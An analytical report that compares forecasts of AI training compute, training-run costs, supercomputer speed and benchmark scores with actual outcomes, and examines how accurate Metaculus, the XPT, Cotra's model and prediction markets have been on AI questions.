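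The question on training compute, Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used* (2022), opened on 12 October 2022, five months before OpenAI released GPT-4. The table compares forecasts for that question and for the fastest public supercomputer with the outcomes. The public column shows the Metaculus Prediction rather than the community prediction.

| Question | Year | Pro median | Public forecast | Measured |
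|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (FLOP) | 2023 | 6.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) |
| Largest training run (FLOP) | 2025 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^26 (Grok 4) |
| Fastest supercomputer (FLOP per second) | 2023 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^18 (Frontier) |
| Fastest supercomputer (FLOP per second) | 2025 | 4.1 × 10^18 | 4.5 × 10^18 | 1.8 × 10^18 (El Capitan) |

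Metaculus published the forecasts as charts, and the figures here come from an unofficial reading of them, so they are less certain than official numbers would be. The Pros' medians for training compute rise 4.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, or 2.1 times a year, and the public's rise fivefold, or about 2.3 times a year. These rates fit the forecasters' written comments, in which they expected compute to double about every ten months, or grow 2.3 times a year.

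For 2025, the Pros' forecast was too low by a factor of 17 and the public's by a factor of about 8. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is very uncertain, but both forecasts would be too low even without it, because Epoch AI also puts Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 above 3 × 10^26 FLOP. All three estimates would have to be at least five times too high for the public forecast to have been high enough, and at least twelve times too high for the Pros' forecast.

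How much of the error came from starting too low, and how much from assuming too little growth, depends on which training run counts as the largest of 2023. If it was GPT-4, the Pros were about 3 times too low for that year and then underestimated the next two years' growth by a factor of about 5. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, two months before releasing it, and its training used an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If that run counts towards 2023, the Pros were nearly 8 times too low for that year and underestimated the later growth by a factor of only about 2.

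### What the forecasters could have known

When the question opened, Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics, had the largest known training run, at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Forecasters thought someone would probably release a larger model soon. They knew OpenAI was likely to release GPT-4 by the end of 2023, but OpenAI had not published how much compute it was using.

A simple extrapolation would have been much more accurate. Researchers had reported earlier in 2022 that training compute was doubling about every six months. At that rate, compute would double seven times between Minerva's release in mid-2022 and the end of 2025. Multiplying Minerva's compute by 128 gives 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 30% below the estimate for Grok 4. Using the forecasters' ten-month doubling time instead gives 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the Grok 4 estimate.

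The forecasters had some grounds for expecting slower growth. The record for training compute had risen only about ninefold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Minerva two years later, or about threefold a year. By 2022, growth had also fallen behind OpenAI's older estimate of a doubling every 3.4 months. Metaculus reports that the forecasters worried about the cost of larger runs and about running out of data in some domains. They expected training compute to eventually grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, and thought this slowdown could begin as early as 2025.

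One Pro estimated that chip performance for the same money improves 1.35 times a year. The rest of the growth in compute has to come from elsewhere, mainly larger budgets and longer training runs. These other sources need to grow 1.7 times a year for compute to grow 2.3 times a year, and 3.7 times a year for compute to grow fivefold, the rate Epoch AI measures. Forecasters seem to have been roughly right about chip improvement but wrong about how many more chips companies would buy and how long they would run them.

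### Why the supercomputer forecasts were too high

The supercomputer question used the TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by speed on a standard benchmark. In 2022 the leader was Frontier, a US government machine that ran at 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second. Forecasters expected two more American machines, Aurora and El Capitan, to be running at full capacity by 2025. One forecaster noted that the target for new machines, just over 2 × 10^18, was a theoretical peak and that the benchmark result would probably be lower. They also thought the US government was unlikely to have a computer five to ten times as fast as Frontier by 2025, because such projects tend to run late.

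All of this was sound and pointed to a result of about 2 × 10^18. Both medians were above 4 × 10^18, although nobody named a machine likely to reach that speed. The medians probably came from extrapolating growth rates. One Pro described multiplying Frontier's speed by 1.53 a year, the average growth since 2011, which gives 3.9 × 10^18 for 2025. The record actually grew by a factor of only 1.18 a year.

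The forecasters expected supercomputers to stay close to their past trend, but growth slowed. They also assumed that training compute would grow much more slowly than it had before, but the past trend continued. Always extending the past trend would have fixed the second error but not the first.

A more specific explanation is that forecasters expected competition in AI to bring more investment in supercomputers, but AI companies put the new investment into private data centres, which they rarely enter in the TOP500. The list's benchmark also uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than AI training needs, so companies have little reason to build machines that do well on it. This explanation fits both errors, but two questions are too few to establish it. The supercomputer record is also hard to forecast because it stays flat for years and then jumps when one new machine starts up.

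### Older forecasts of compute

In an earlier Metaculus tournament, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, forecasters overestimated progress in compute rather than underestimating it, as Prieto found in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023).

Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* (2021) collected forecasts of the compute used in the largest training run by several dates. For one early date, 43 people gave a median of 16,980 petaFLOPS-days, with the middle half of the forecast between 7,718 and 37,330. Metaculus recorded a result of 13,500, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the median was about a quarter too high. Metaculus has also displayed a result of 321,000 beside this forecast. That figure probably belongs to a later date, because the forecast earned a positive score, which would be unlikely if it had missed by a factor of 19.

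The record then rose abruptly. For the other resolved dates, Metaculus lists results of 31,700 petaFLOPS-days, which matches Minerva, and 321,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Forecasters who had lowered their forecasts in response to the earlier results would have done so just before a tenfold jump.

Forecasting for the two remaining dates closed in March 2025. The median forecast for the nearer date is 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released four months later. The match is less impressive because Epoch AI had already estimated Grok 3's compute at nearly that amount.

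The further date is probably the end of 2030, when the question is due to resolve. The median forecast for that date is 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP, about 12 times the estimate for Grok 4, which implies growth of 1.6 times a year from mid-2025. The crowd also gave a one-in-four chance that the record will be below 6.1 × 10^26, hardly above Grok 4. If compute kept growing at the rate of recent years, the record would pass the median during 2027. The crowd expected an even sharper slowdown than the one forecasters in the 2022 tournament wrongly predicted, though there may be good reasons to expect a slowdown, including limits on chips and on the length of training runs.

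### What the largest run would cost

XPT participants forecast how much anyone would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, and could revise their answers until 31 October 2022. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the superforecasters' median for 2024 as $35 million. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered. The 90% interval around their median extended to $70 million. It shows how much the median might have varied with a different group of superforecasters, but gives little information about the range of outcomes they considered possible.

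The forecasters' medians for spending on the largest training run were $35 million in 2024 and about $300 million in 2050, which imply a doubling every 8.4 years. Their median for 2030 must have been between those two figures. Many of them had estimated the cost of the largest run at the time and applied a modest multiplier.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a very different method to forecast the same quantity in her 2020 report, which estimated when developers would be able to afford enough compute to train an AI that would transform the economy. She forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. For later years, she estimated how much a company would pay for such a system and what share of the project's budget would go to the final training run, then worked backwards to a growth rate. She projected that spending would double every two years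 until 2040, then grow more slowly until it reached a ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy.

The two forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 30, and the extra year in Cotra's explains little of that. She also thought the most expensive run would probably be unreleased, and that unreleased runs might cost two to eight times as much as released ones. The XPT question counted unreleased models too, but its forecasters did not mention them. Even multiplying their median by eight gives only $280 million. The forecasts of the XPT's experts, who were mostly from fields other than AI, tended to be closer to Cotra's by about a factor of ten, so the experts probably missed by less than the superforecasters.

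Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* resolved at $178 million for its first year, which must be 2023. That is five times the superforecasters' median for 2024 and more than double the upper end of their interval. Metaculus has since listed $734 million, which looks like the figure for 2025 but may be a forecast. If it is the actual 2025 result, Cotra's $1 billion was 36% too high, and the most expensive run of 2025 cost more than twice what the superforecasters expected for 2050.

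These costs depend heavily on the accounting method. Epoch AI spreads the price of the chips over their useful life and charges a training run only for the part it uses, plus energy. A developer that had to rent the same chips would pay more. In 2023 Hadshar compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run up to then. That estimate already exceeded the XPT median but was less than a tenth of Cotra's $1 billion. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the record cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. The superforecasters' forecast was too low on either method. Cotra's was probably too high, though the size of the error could depend heavily on the method.

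Forecast and measured spending differ more in growth rate than in level. Epoch AI finds that spending on the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, doubling in under ten months. The superforecasters' 8.4-year doubling time amounts to about 9% growth a year. Cotra's two-year doubling time amounts to 41% a year, also far below the measured rate, but she applied it only after 2025, from a starting point that already allowed for a large increase.

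The XPT also covered the price of computation. The superforecasters' median implied that a dollar would buy 7 × 10^17 FLOP in 2024, but by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate of the actual figure was already outside their 90% interval. Some participants had relied on old data and predicted future prices higher than buyers were already paying. Cotra's 2022 update gave 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar for 2025, which was closer but also too low. Its figure was higher than the XPT's partly because big companies get discounts and the XPT question asked for retail prices.

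Cotra's model calculates a run's training compute by multiplying its cost by the FLOP each dollar buys. Her 2020 report assumed $1 billion of spending and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, which gives 4 × 10^26 FLOP, very close to Epoch AI's later estimate for Grok 4. This was partly luck, since she seems to have overestimated the spending and greatly underestimated the FLOP per dollar. If she had updated only the FLOP per dollar in 2022 and kept the $1 billion, her forecast would have risen to 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly eight times the Grok 4 estimate. However, she became more doubtful that year that anyone would spend $1 billion by 2025. With the XPT medians as inputs, the model gives about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for 2024, half the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and puts transformative AI decades later.

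### Forecasts made after GPT-4

The forecasters on Metaculus's cost question did much better than the superforecasters, but they had an easier task because the question opened on 19 June 2023, after GPT-4's release and halfway through the first year it covered. The 25 forecasters gave a median of $128 million for 2023, and the middle half of their forecast ran from $60 million to $214 million. The actual figure was $178 million, which was 39% above the median but inside that range.

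In December 2024, Metaculus recorded median forecasts of $379 million and $891 million for the next two dates in the series. The answer scale ended at $1 billion, and the forecast for the last date was close to that limit. Forecasters could indicate that a run would probably cost more than $1 billion, but not whether they expected $2 billion or $20 billion. If costs keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, the series will soon show only that they have passed the limit.

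In May 2025, Epoch AI also published a forecast of how many notable AI models will have used more than 10^26 FLOP. It first estimates the compute of the largest training run in each future year from spending, chip performance per dollar and the length of training. It then assumes that the compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it was from 2010 to 2024, with an adjustment for how many developers keep up with the leader. Finally, it estimates how many notable models will come out each year, draws that many at random from the distribution and counts those above the threshold.

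Epoch AI's median projection extends the trends, with training compute growing by a factor of 4.6 a year until 2030. It gives about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario, in which AI progress disappoints and investment stops growing, gives about 10 by the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030. An aggressive scenario, in which investors expect AI to earn trillions of dollars, gives about 80 by the start of 2027 and 528 by 2030. The median and aggressive scenarios initially required implausible amounts of electricity in 2030, so Epoch AI reduced the assumed investment in both.

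The investment figures in these scenarios are not comparable with the training costs above. Epoch AI's $200 billion figure for 2030 is the purchase price of the hardware in the largest cluster of chips, and a single training run would use up only a fraction of its value.

So far the measured count is well short of the projection. Epoch AI's estimates from August 2026 put at least three models above the threshold: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, all released in 2025. The projection includes only models with their own new training run, so later versions built on the same base model are not counted separately. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model.

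The shortfall may mean that developers trained fewer models of this size than Epoch AI expected, or that the count misses some. GPT-5 is evidence for the first explanation, because its estimated training compute is below the threshold and the projection did not account for a leading company choosing a smaller run. But Epoch AI also has no compute estimates for most of the leading closed models of 2026, any of which could be above the threshold. It had recognised that undisclosed compute would affect the count, but judged the effect small compared with the gap between its scenarios, because the share of notable models with a known figure had been rising. That share has since fallen sharply for the leading models. The count of three is therefore a minimum, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether the true number is nearer 5 or 30.

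*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, another 2025 study, makes the same kind of forecast up to 2028. It models several scenarios for how future releases will be distributed by compute and counts the models above each threshold. Its main source is Epoch AI's database of notable models, so agreement between the two projections would mostly show that similar methods give similar answers on the same data.

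### How many independent forecasts this is

The tournament, the XPT, Cotra's report and the Metaculus series contain more than a dozen numbers but far fewer independent judgements. The tournament's four medians for training compute amount to little more than one forecast, because the Pros and the public used the same website at the same time, and the figures for 2023 and 2025 shared a starting point and a growth rate. The behaviour Metaculus saw most often was forecasters, especially the Pros, citing one another's comments and changing their predictions in response. They also consulted other Metaculus questions. XPT participants worked in teams and exchanged written arguments, so their 31 or 32 answers were not independent either.

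About three independent forecasts for 2023 to 2025 were made before GPT-4: those from Metaculus, the XPT's superforecasters and Cotra. The Metaculus and XPT forecasts were much too low. Cotra's was too high on cost but close on compute.

The outcomes are also not independent of each other. Training compute and training cost rose together because a few companies decided to spend far more on AI, so the Metaculus and XPT forecasts failed for largely the same reason. Both results also depend on Epoch AI. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) takes its figures from Epoch AI's database, and the tournament's usual rules settle each question with the first credible figure that Our World in Data reports, even if it is later revised. An error in Epoch AI's estimates could therefore distort nearly every score here.

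## The accuracy of Metaculus forecasts on AI questions

Only a small part of the forecasting record on AI concerns training compute. Metaculus has also asked about benchmark scores, funding for AI companies, new laws, export bans and the popularity of research fields. By the spring of 2023, more than 150 of its AI questions had resolved, enough to calculate average scores. An outside analyst and Metaculus staff calculated them within months of each other and disagreed about whether the crowd's forecasts were much better than chance.

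### The dispute of 2023

In March 2023 an outside analyst reported average Brier scores for the community prediction, using Metaculus's track-record page. The average was 0.126 for all questions and 0.237 for those in the "artificial intelligence" category. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so the analyst concluded that the community's AI forecasts were close to random.

Metaculus (2023) published a reply that May. Its staff counted more questions as AI-related and scored 64 yes-or-no questions, on which 2,052 people had made 10,497 forecasts. They also used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to score 88 continuous questions, which ask for a number or a date. On those, 1,114 people had made 13,683 forecasts.

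A skill score expresses each result as an improvement on a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 100%, and forecasts that match the baseline have a skill of 0%. Forecasts worse than the baseline have negative skill, with no lower limit, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains. The table shows the skill calculated from Metaculus's results with this formula.

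| Forecast | Questions | Score | Baseline | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 64 yes-or-no | 0.207 | 0.25 (always 50%) | 17% |
| Metaculus Prediction | 64 yes-or-no | 0.182 | 0.25 (always 50%) | 27% |
| Community prediction | 88 continuous | 0.096 | 0.172 (uniform guess) | 44% |
| Metaculus Prediction | 88 continuous | 0.103 | 0.172 (uniform guess) | 40% |

The same formula gives a skill of 5% for the analyst's figure of 0.237 and 50% for the figure of 0.126 on all questions. Metaculus's larger sample raised the estimate of the community's skill on yes-or-no AI questions from 5% to 17%, still about a third of its skill across the site.

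Metaculus argued that nobody could reach a score of 0.207 by chance, since random guesses score 0.33 on average. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on average for events with a probability between 30% and 70%. The staff also simulated the 64 questions many times, using the community's average forecast as the probability that each would resolve Yes. The simulated scores were worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the real score is compatible with perfect calibration.

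Good calibration requires little skill, so it does not settle the dispute. A better test is whether the score is further below 0.25 than luck would explain. When forecasts are around 20% or 30%, scores on single questions typically vary by about 0.2, so an average over 64 independent questions has a standard error of roughly 0.2 / √64 = 0.025. By this estimate, the community's score of 0.207 is 1.7 standard errors better than 0.25, which is only suggestive. The Metaculus Prediction's score is 2.7 standard errors better, which luck is unlikely to explain. Both results are weaker evidence if the questions are related, as AI questions often are.

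For the continuous questions, luck is a much less likely explanation. Metaculus resampled the 88 questions repeatedly and found less than a 0.1% chance of a score as bad as the baseline's. However, the baseline is a uniform guess, which is easy to beat because it spreads probability evenly over the whole range a question allows. If the record on a benchmark already stands at 70%, for example, a uniform guess gives a 70% chance to the impossible result that the record will be lower.

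The community's score of 0.096 is what a forecaster would get by naming a single number for each question and missing by about a tenth of the range. On many questions, repeating the latest known value might have done as well, but Metaculus compared the forecasts only with the uniform guess. It concluded that forecasters did better on continuous questions than on yes-or-no ones, which is hard to judge because the two types of question have different baselines.

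The Metaculus Prediction did better than the community prediction on yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on continuous ones. It gave more weight to forecasters with good records and "extremised" the combined forecast, meaning it made the forecast more confident. Peter Mühlbacher, a Metaculus researcher who co-wrote the reply, said that the community had already been overconfident on the continuous AI questions where it did worst, so extremising made those forecasts even worse.

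### Which questions counted

The analyst used a single category on the track-record page, while Metaculus combined four, including one for the series "Forecasting AI Progress". Metaculus said the 0.237 figure came from a small subset of its AI questions. That is true if continuous questions are included, but the analyst's category had about 46 yes-or-no questions, compared with 64 in Metaculus's sample. If the larger sample contained all of the smaller one, the community must have averaged about 0.13 on the 18 extra questions, close to its average for the whole site.

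The analyst reported that the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.168 in the narrower category and 0.182 in the wider sample. Adding questions made this forecast look worse, although it had made the platform's other forecast look better. Neither choice of categories was obviously wrong, and a difference of a few hundredths is about what luck could produce in samples this small.

Both samples mixed very different subjects. Metaculus acknowledged that good forecasts about AI legislation or the popularity of a research field do not guarantee good forecasts about what AI systems will be able to do. It defended the wide selection partly because mistakes about the drivers of progress, such as access to hardware, can cause errors in forecasts of general AI. That is a good reason to look at hardware questions, but averaging them with questions about company strategy makes it impossible to see on which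 subjects the forecasters were right.

### How often the answer was yes

Always answering 50% is a weak baseline when most questions resolve No. According to the analyst's data, 36.5% of the yes-or-no AI questions resolved Yes. Someone who gave that probability for every question would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community's 0.237. Nobody could have known that share beforehand, but answering 30% every time, about the share that resolved Yes on the rest of the site, would have scored 0.236.

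If Metaculus's 64 questions resolved Yes at the same rate, using that rate as the baseline instead of 50% lowers the community's skill from 17% to about 11% and the Metaculus Prediction's from 27% to about 22%.

The same problem affects an earlier study, Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021), which covers 64 resolved questions of all types. It used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life. Forty-one of the questions asked whether some development in AI would happen by a given date, usually within a few months. The community scored 0.203 on these, 19% better than always answering 50%. But only 11 of the 41 developments happened, and giving each a 30% chance would have scored slightly better than the community, at 0.197.

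This is partly due to the small number of forecasters. At the point where Dillon took the forecasts, the median question on Metaculus's separate AI site had 12 predictions, compared with 39 on the main site.

### When the forecasts were scored

A question's score depends heavily on which forecasts count. Suppose the community gives an event a 50% chance for 30 days, raises this to 90% for the last 10 days, and the event happens. The final forecast scores 0.01, but the average over the question's whole life is (30 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.01) / 40 = 0.19. The average also reflects how much forecasters knew earlier, whereas the final score mostly reflects whether they kept up with the news.

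Both 2023 analyses averaged scores over the whole life of each question, so differences in when forecasts were scored do not explain the gap between 0.237 and 0.207. But Metaculus's track-record page showed scores at resolution by default. On that measure, the community scored 0.198 on AI questions and 0.092 on all questions. A reader comparing the page with a published study could easily have mixed the two measures.

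The analyst also calculated scores for forecasts made at different times before resolution.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community prediction, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | All questions | Community prediction, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 1,710 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 1,463 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 777 | 0.127 |
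| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 334 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 57 | 0.133 |

A year before resolution, the community's AI forecasts scored slightly worse than always answering 50%. There were only 13 questions, so a single outcome could change this result. A 70% forecast, for example, would score 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it did not, which would shift the 13-question average by 0.03. The three-year row covers one question, on which the community gave the actual outcome about a 46% chance and the Metaculus Prediction for that outcome was about 92%.

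Each row also contains a different set of questions, because only those open for at least a year can have a forecast from a year before resolution. Across the whole site, long-running questions resolved Yes somewhat less often, which makes a good score easier to get. That may be why the Metaculus Prediction appears to improve as the forecasts get older. Comparing the two forecasts within a row avoids this problem because both cover the same questions. At one year, the Metaculus Prediction's score was less than half the community's, so weighting and extremising may have helped a lot on early AI forecasts, though thirteen questions are too few to be sure.

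People usually consult AI forecasts years before the answer is known, but in 2023 Metaculus had almost no resolved AI questions for measuring the accuracy of forecasts made that far ahead.

### The AI Progress Tournament

The AI Progress Tournament, whose questions Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, provides a better breakdown by subject. Prieto analysed the results in an article on the website of Open Philanthropy (2023), now called Coefficient Giving. Metaculus offered prize money and asked 111 questions with horizons of six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly. Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed and warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

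To check for bias, Prieto found the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each result fell. Across all questions, the results were spread evenly over the percentiles, as they should be for unbiased forecasts, but the results for individual subjects were skewed in different directions.

| Subject | Typical question | What forecasters expected |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a test of AI | Too little progress |
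| Compute | Chip performance per dollar, supercomputer capacity | Too much progress |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a field | Too much growth |
| Economics | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too much growth, possibly by chance |

The difference between benchmarks and the other subjects was statistically significant, though less clearly for economics. One interpretation is that AI systems improved quickly on well-defined tests while their economic effects and the attention they received lagged. Prieto doubted this, arguing that supercomputer capacity is a poor measure of AI progress and that the number of papers published over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on a field's growth. The largest errors in the compute forecasts came from a jump in chip prices, which he attributed to pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

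The result on benchmarks is therefore the most informative. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus forecasts had really underestimated progress on them, but he did not assume that they would continue to, because forecasters may have learned from the experience. Metaculus later opened a question on whether the underestimation would continue.

Prieto measured accuracy with the log score, where higher is better. It compares the probability density that forecasters gave to the actual result with the density a uniform guess would have given. A score of 0 means the two were equal, and each additional point means the forecasters' density doubles. The tournament's average score was 0.70, or about 1.6 times the uniform density. The average for all continuous questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or 4.5 times the uniform density.

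Prieto described this as narrowly beating chance and noted that about 70% of the forecasts had positive scores. Mühlbacher replied that even a perfect forecast can have a negative score. For instance, the total of two dice can take 11 values, and someone who knows the exact probability of each beats a uniform guess only two times in three, because the very low and very high totals each have less than a 1 in 11 chance. He added that many tournament questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. Final forecasts on typical questions can use much more recent news, so the comparison with 2.17 was unfair to the tournament. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat.

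The Metaculus Prediction did not score noticeably worse on questions that closed about two years before resolution than on those that closed less than a year before. Its accuracy did not decline on yes-or-no questions either, although the community's did. Both samples are small, and the tournament questions may have differed in difficulty.

Larger crowds did not do better either. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and neither the number of forecasters nor the number of forecasts was correlated with the score. In the March analysis, crowd size and accuracy on AI questions were also almost uncorrelated. One would expect this if a few dozen people were enough to cancel most of the random error and the remaining errors were common to most forecasters.

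Accuracy may depend more on who forecasts than on how many people do. In a smaller series of AI questions from late 2019 and early 2020, top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged a score of 1.77 on continuous questions, or 3.4 times the uniform density. However, only 11 of those questions had resolved, and they may have been easier.

### Too much progress or too little?

The tournament's forecasters underestimated benchmark results, but Dillon had found weak signs that the Metaculus community expected AI developments too soon. Its forecasts on his 41 yes-or-no questions implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would have been 2.5%. The forecasts of more sceptical members, at the 25th percentile, implied about 14 developments, which raised the chance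 to 25%. The questions were not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the 2.5% figure suggests.

Dillon had 41 questions that asked for a date. The community had given five of them at least a 75% chance of resolving by the time of his analysis, but only two had, though one of the other three arguably should have. Seven of the 41 had resolved in total, six of them earlier than the community's median date. This is weak evidence that the community's dates were too late, because questions whose events came late were still open and so weren't counted.

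On 16 questions about quantities, Dillon found no lean towards fast or slow progress, with eight results on each side. But the community was overconfident, as only two results fell in the middle half of its forecasts, where about eight should have been. If the forecast ranges had been the right width and the questions independent, the chance of two or fewer results falling there would have been about 0.2%. Both successful forecasts were about the number of papers on a topic, which people could estimate by extending recent growth.

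The wording of the questions may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. A question about whether a development will happen can resolve No for reasons unrelated to what AI systems can do. Dillon mentions a task on which performance did not improve because apparently nobody had tried, and a case where a system met the technical requirement but its developers had not submitted the result to a journal. Popular benchmarks, by contrast, attract many competing teams, and any of them can raise the best score. Forecasters could therefore have overestimated how often specific events would happen by a deadline while underestimating how fast the best scores would rise.

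The studies from 2021 and 2023 also cover some of the same questions, so they are not independent tests. Metaculus's sample included the "Forecasting AI Progress" series, and Dillon used questions from the separate AI site that hosted the 2019–20 series. All the studies cover periods that ended before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and none scores forecasts about the reasoning models and agents that followed.

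### Scores since 2023

No comparable study of Metaculus's AI questions from 2025 or 2026 appears to exist. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers more recent forecasts, but they came from a survey rather than a forecasting platform.

Little of the growing research on prediction markets separates AI from other subjects. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025 to compare calibration in sports, politics, cryptocurrency, finance, weather and entertainment. For Polymarket, Le grouped technology launches with celebrity events and internet memes in a leftover category.

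Le found that errors in market prices varied by topic and by time to the outcome, so a market's overall record is weak evidence of its accuracy on AI. Political prices stayed too close to 50%. Le estimates that a political event priced at 70 cents a week before the outcome happened about 83% of the time. Weather prices in the last two days were too extreme. Prices also tended to be too close to 50% when the outcome was more than a month away. AI contracts may share this last tendency, especially since many run for a long time, but Le's data don't show whether they do.

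The only recent scores for AI markets come from *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a 2026 post that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to collect resolved yes-or-no markets from Manifold. The 4,215 markets tagged "ai" resolved Yes 31.8% of the time. Compared with always forecasting that probability, their prices had a skill of 17% three days after opening, 31% halfway through and 64% three days before resolution. Three days after opening, skill was 31% for markets about ChatGPT, 16% for technical AI timelines and 11% for AI safety. Across all of Manifold, new markets that took about a year to resolve had almost no skill.

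A reader then pointed out that the analysis excluded markets that had fewer than three traders or lasted less than a week, which nobody could have known when the early prices formed. The author accepted the criticism, found the flaw difficult to fix and said he would withdraw the post. Its figures may still be roughly right, but they come from play-money markets and are too uncertain to make up for the lack of recent Metaculus scores.

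## Forecasts of benchmark scores and why most were too low

Prieto's finding that Metaculus forecasters underestimated benchmark scores fits most of the other evidence. Professional forecasters, superforecasters and AI experts have all predicted lower scores than AI systems reached, and systems sometimes reached the predicted scores years earlier than forecast. But a few groups came close and at least one guessed too high, which makes it harder to say how much to adjust today's forecasts.

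### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest to forecast the best scores AI systems would achieve on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether systems could recognise actions in videos and whether they could classify images slightly altered to mislead them. The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000.

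When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025. In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) recalled that the 2025 figure had surprised him, since most people would score below 50%. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022, three years earlier than forecast. On MMLU, forecasters expected 57.1% for 2022, but the best system scored about 68%. Both results fell in the far tail of the forecast distributions. Scores rose somewhat faster than expected on the video benchmark and more slowly than expected on the misleading images.

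Google published Minerva's result on the day the first forecasts resolved. If it had published a day later, Steinhardt would have compared the forecast of 12.7% with a much lower score. The size of the first-year error is therefore partly an accident of timing, but the forecasters had not expected a score near 50% before 2025.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought this might have affected his MMLU forecast. He thought the MATH score of 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, using software without that limit. Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had given only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score four years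 later.

The next year's forecasts were better. In July 2022, shortly after Minerva, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus community had made similar forecasts. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. At one point their MMLU median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%.

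### The XPT's AI questions

Minerva was released while the XPT's participants were making their forecasts, between June and October 2022. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. They raised their forecasts in the final round, but the new forecasts were still too low.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests whether a model understands long texts.

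| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmark scores, the percentages appear to be the chances each group gave to a result at least as high as the actual one. If so, an unbiased group would average about 50%. The experts were close to 50% on QuALITY and well below it on the other two benchmarks.

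The same tournament's forecasters expected too much from green technology, so general pessimism about technology can't explain why their forecasts of benchmark scores were too low. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

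Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have understood their field better, or they may have shared a tendency among specialists to expect a lot from the technology they work on.

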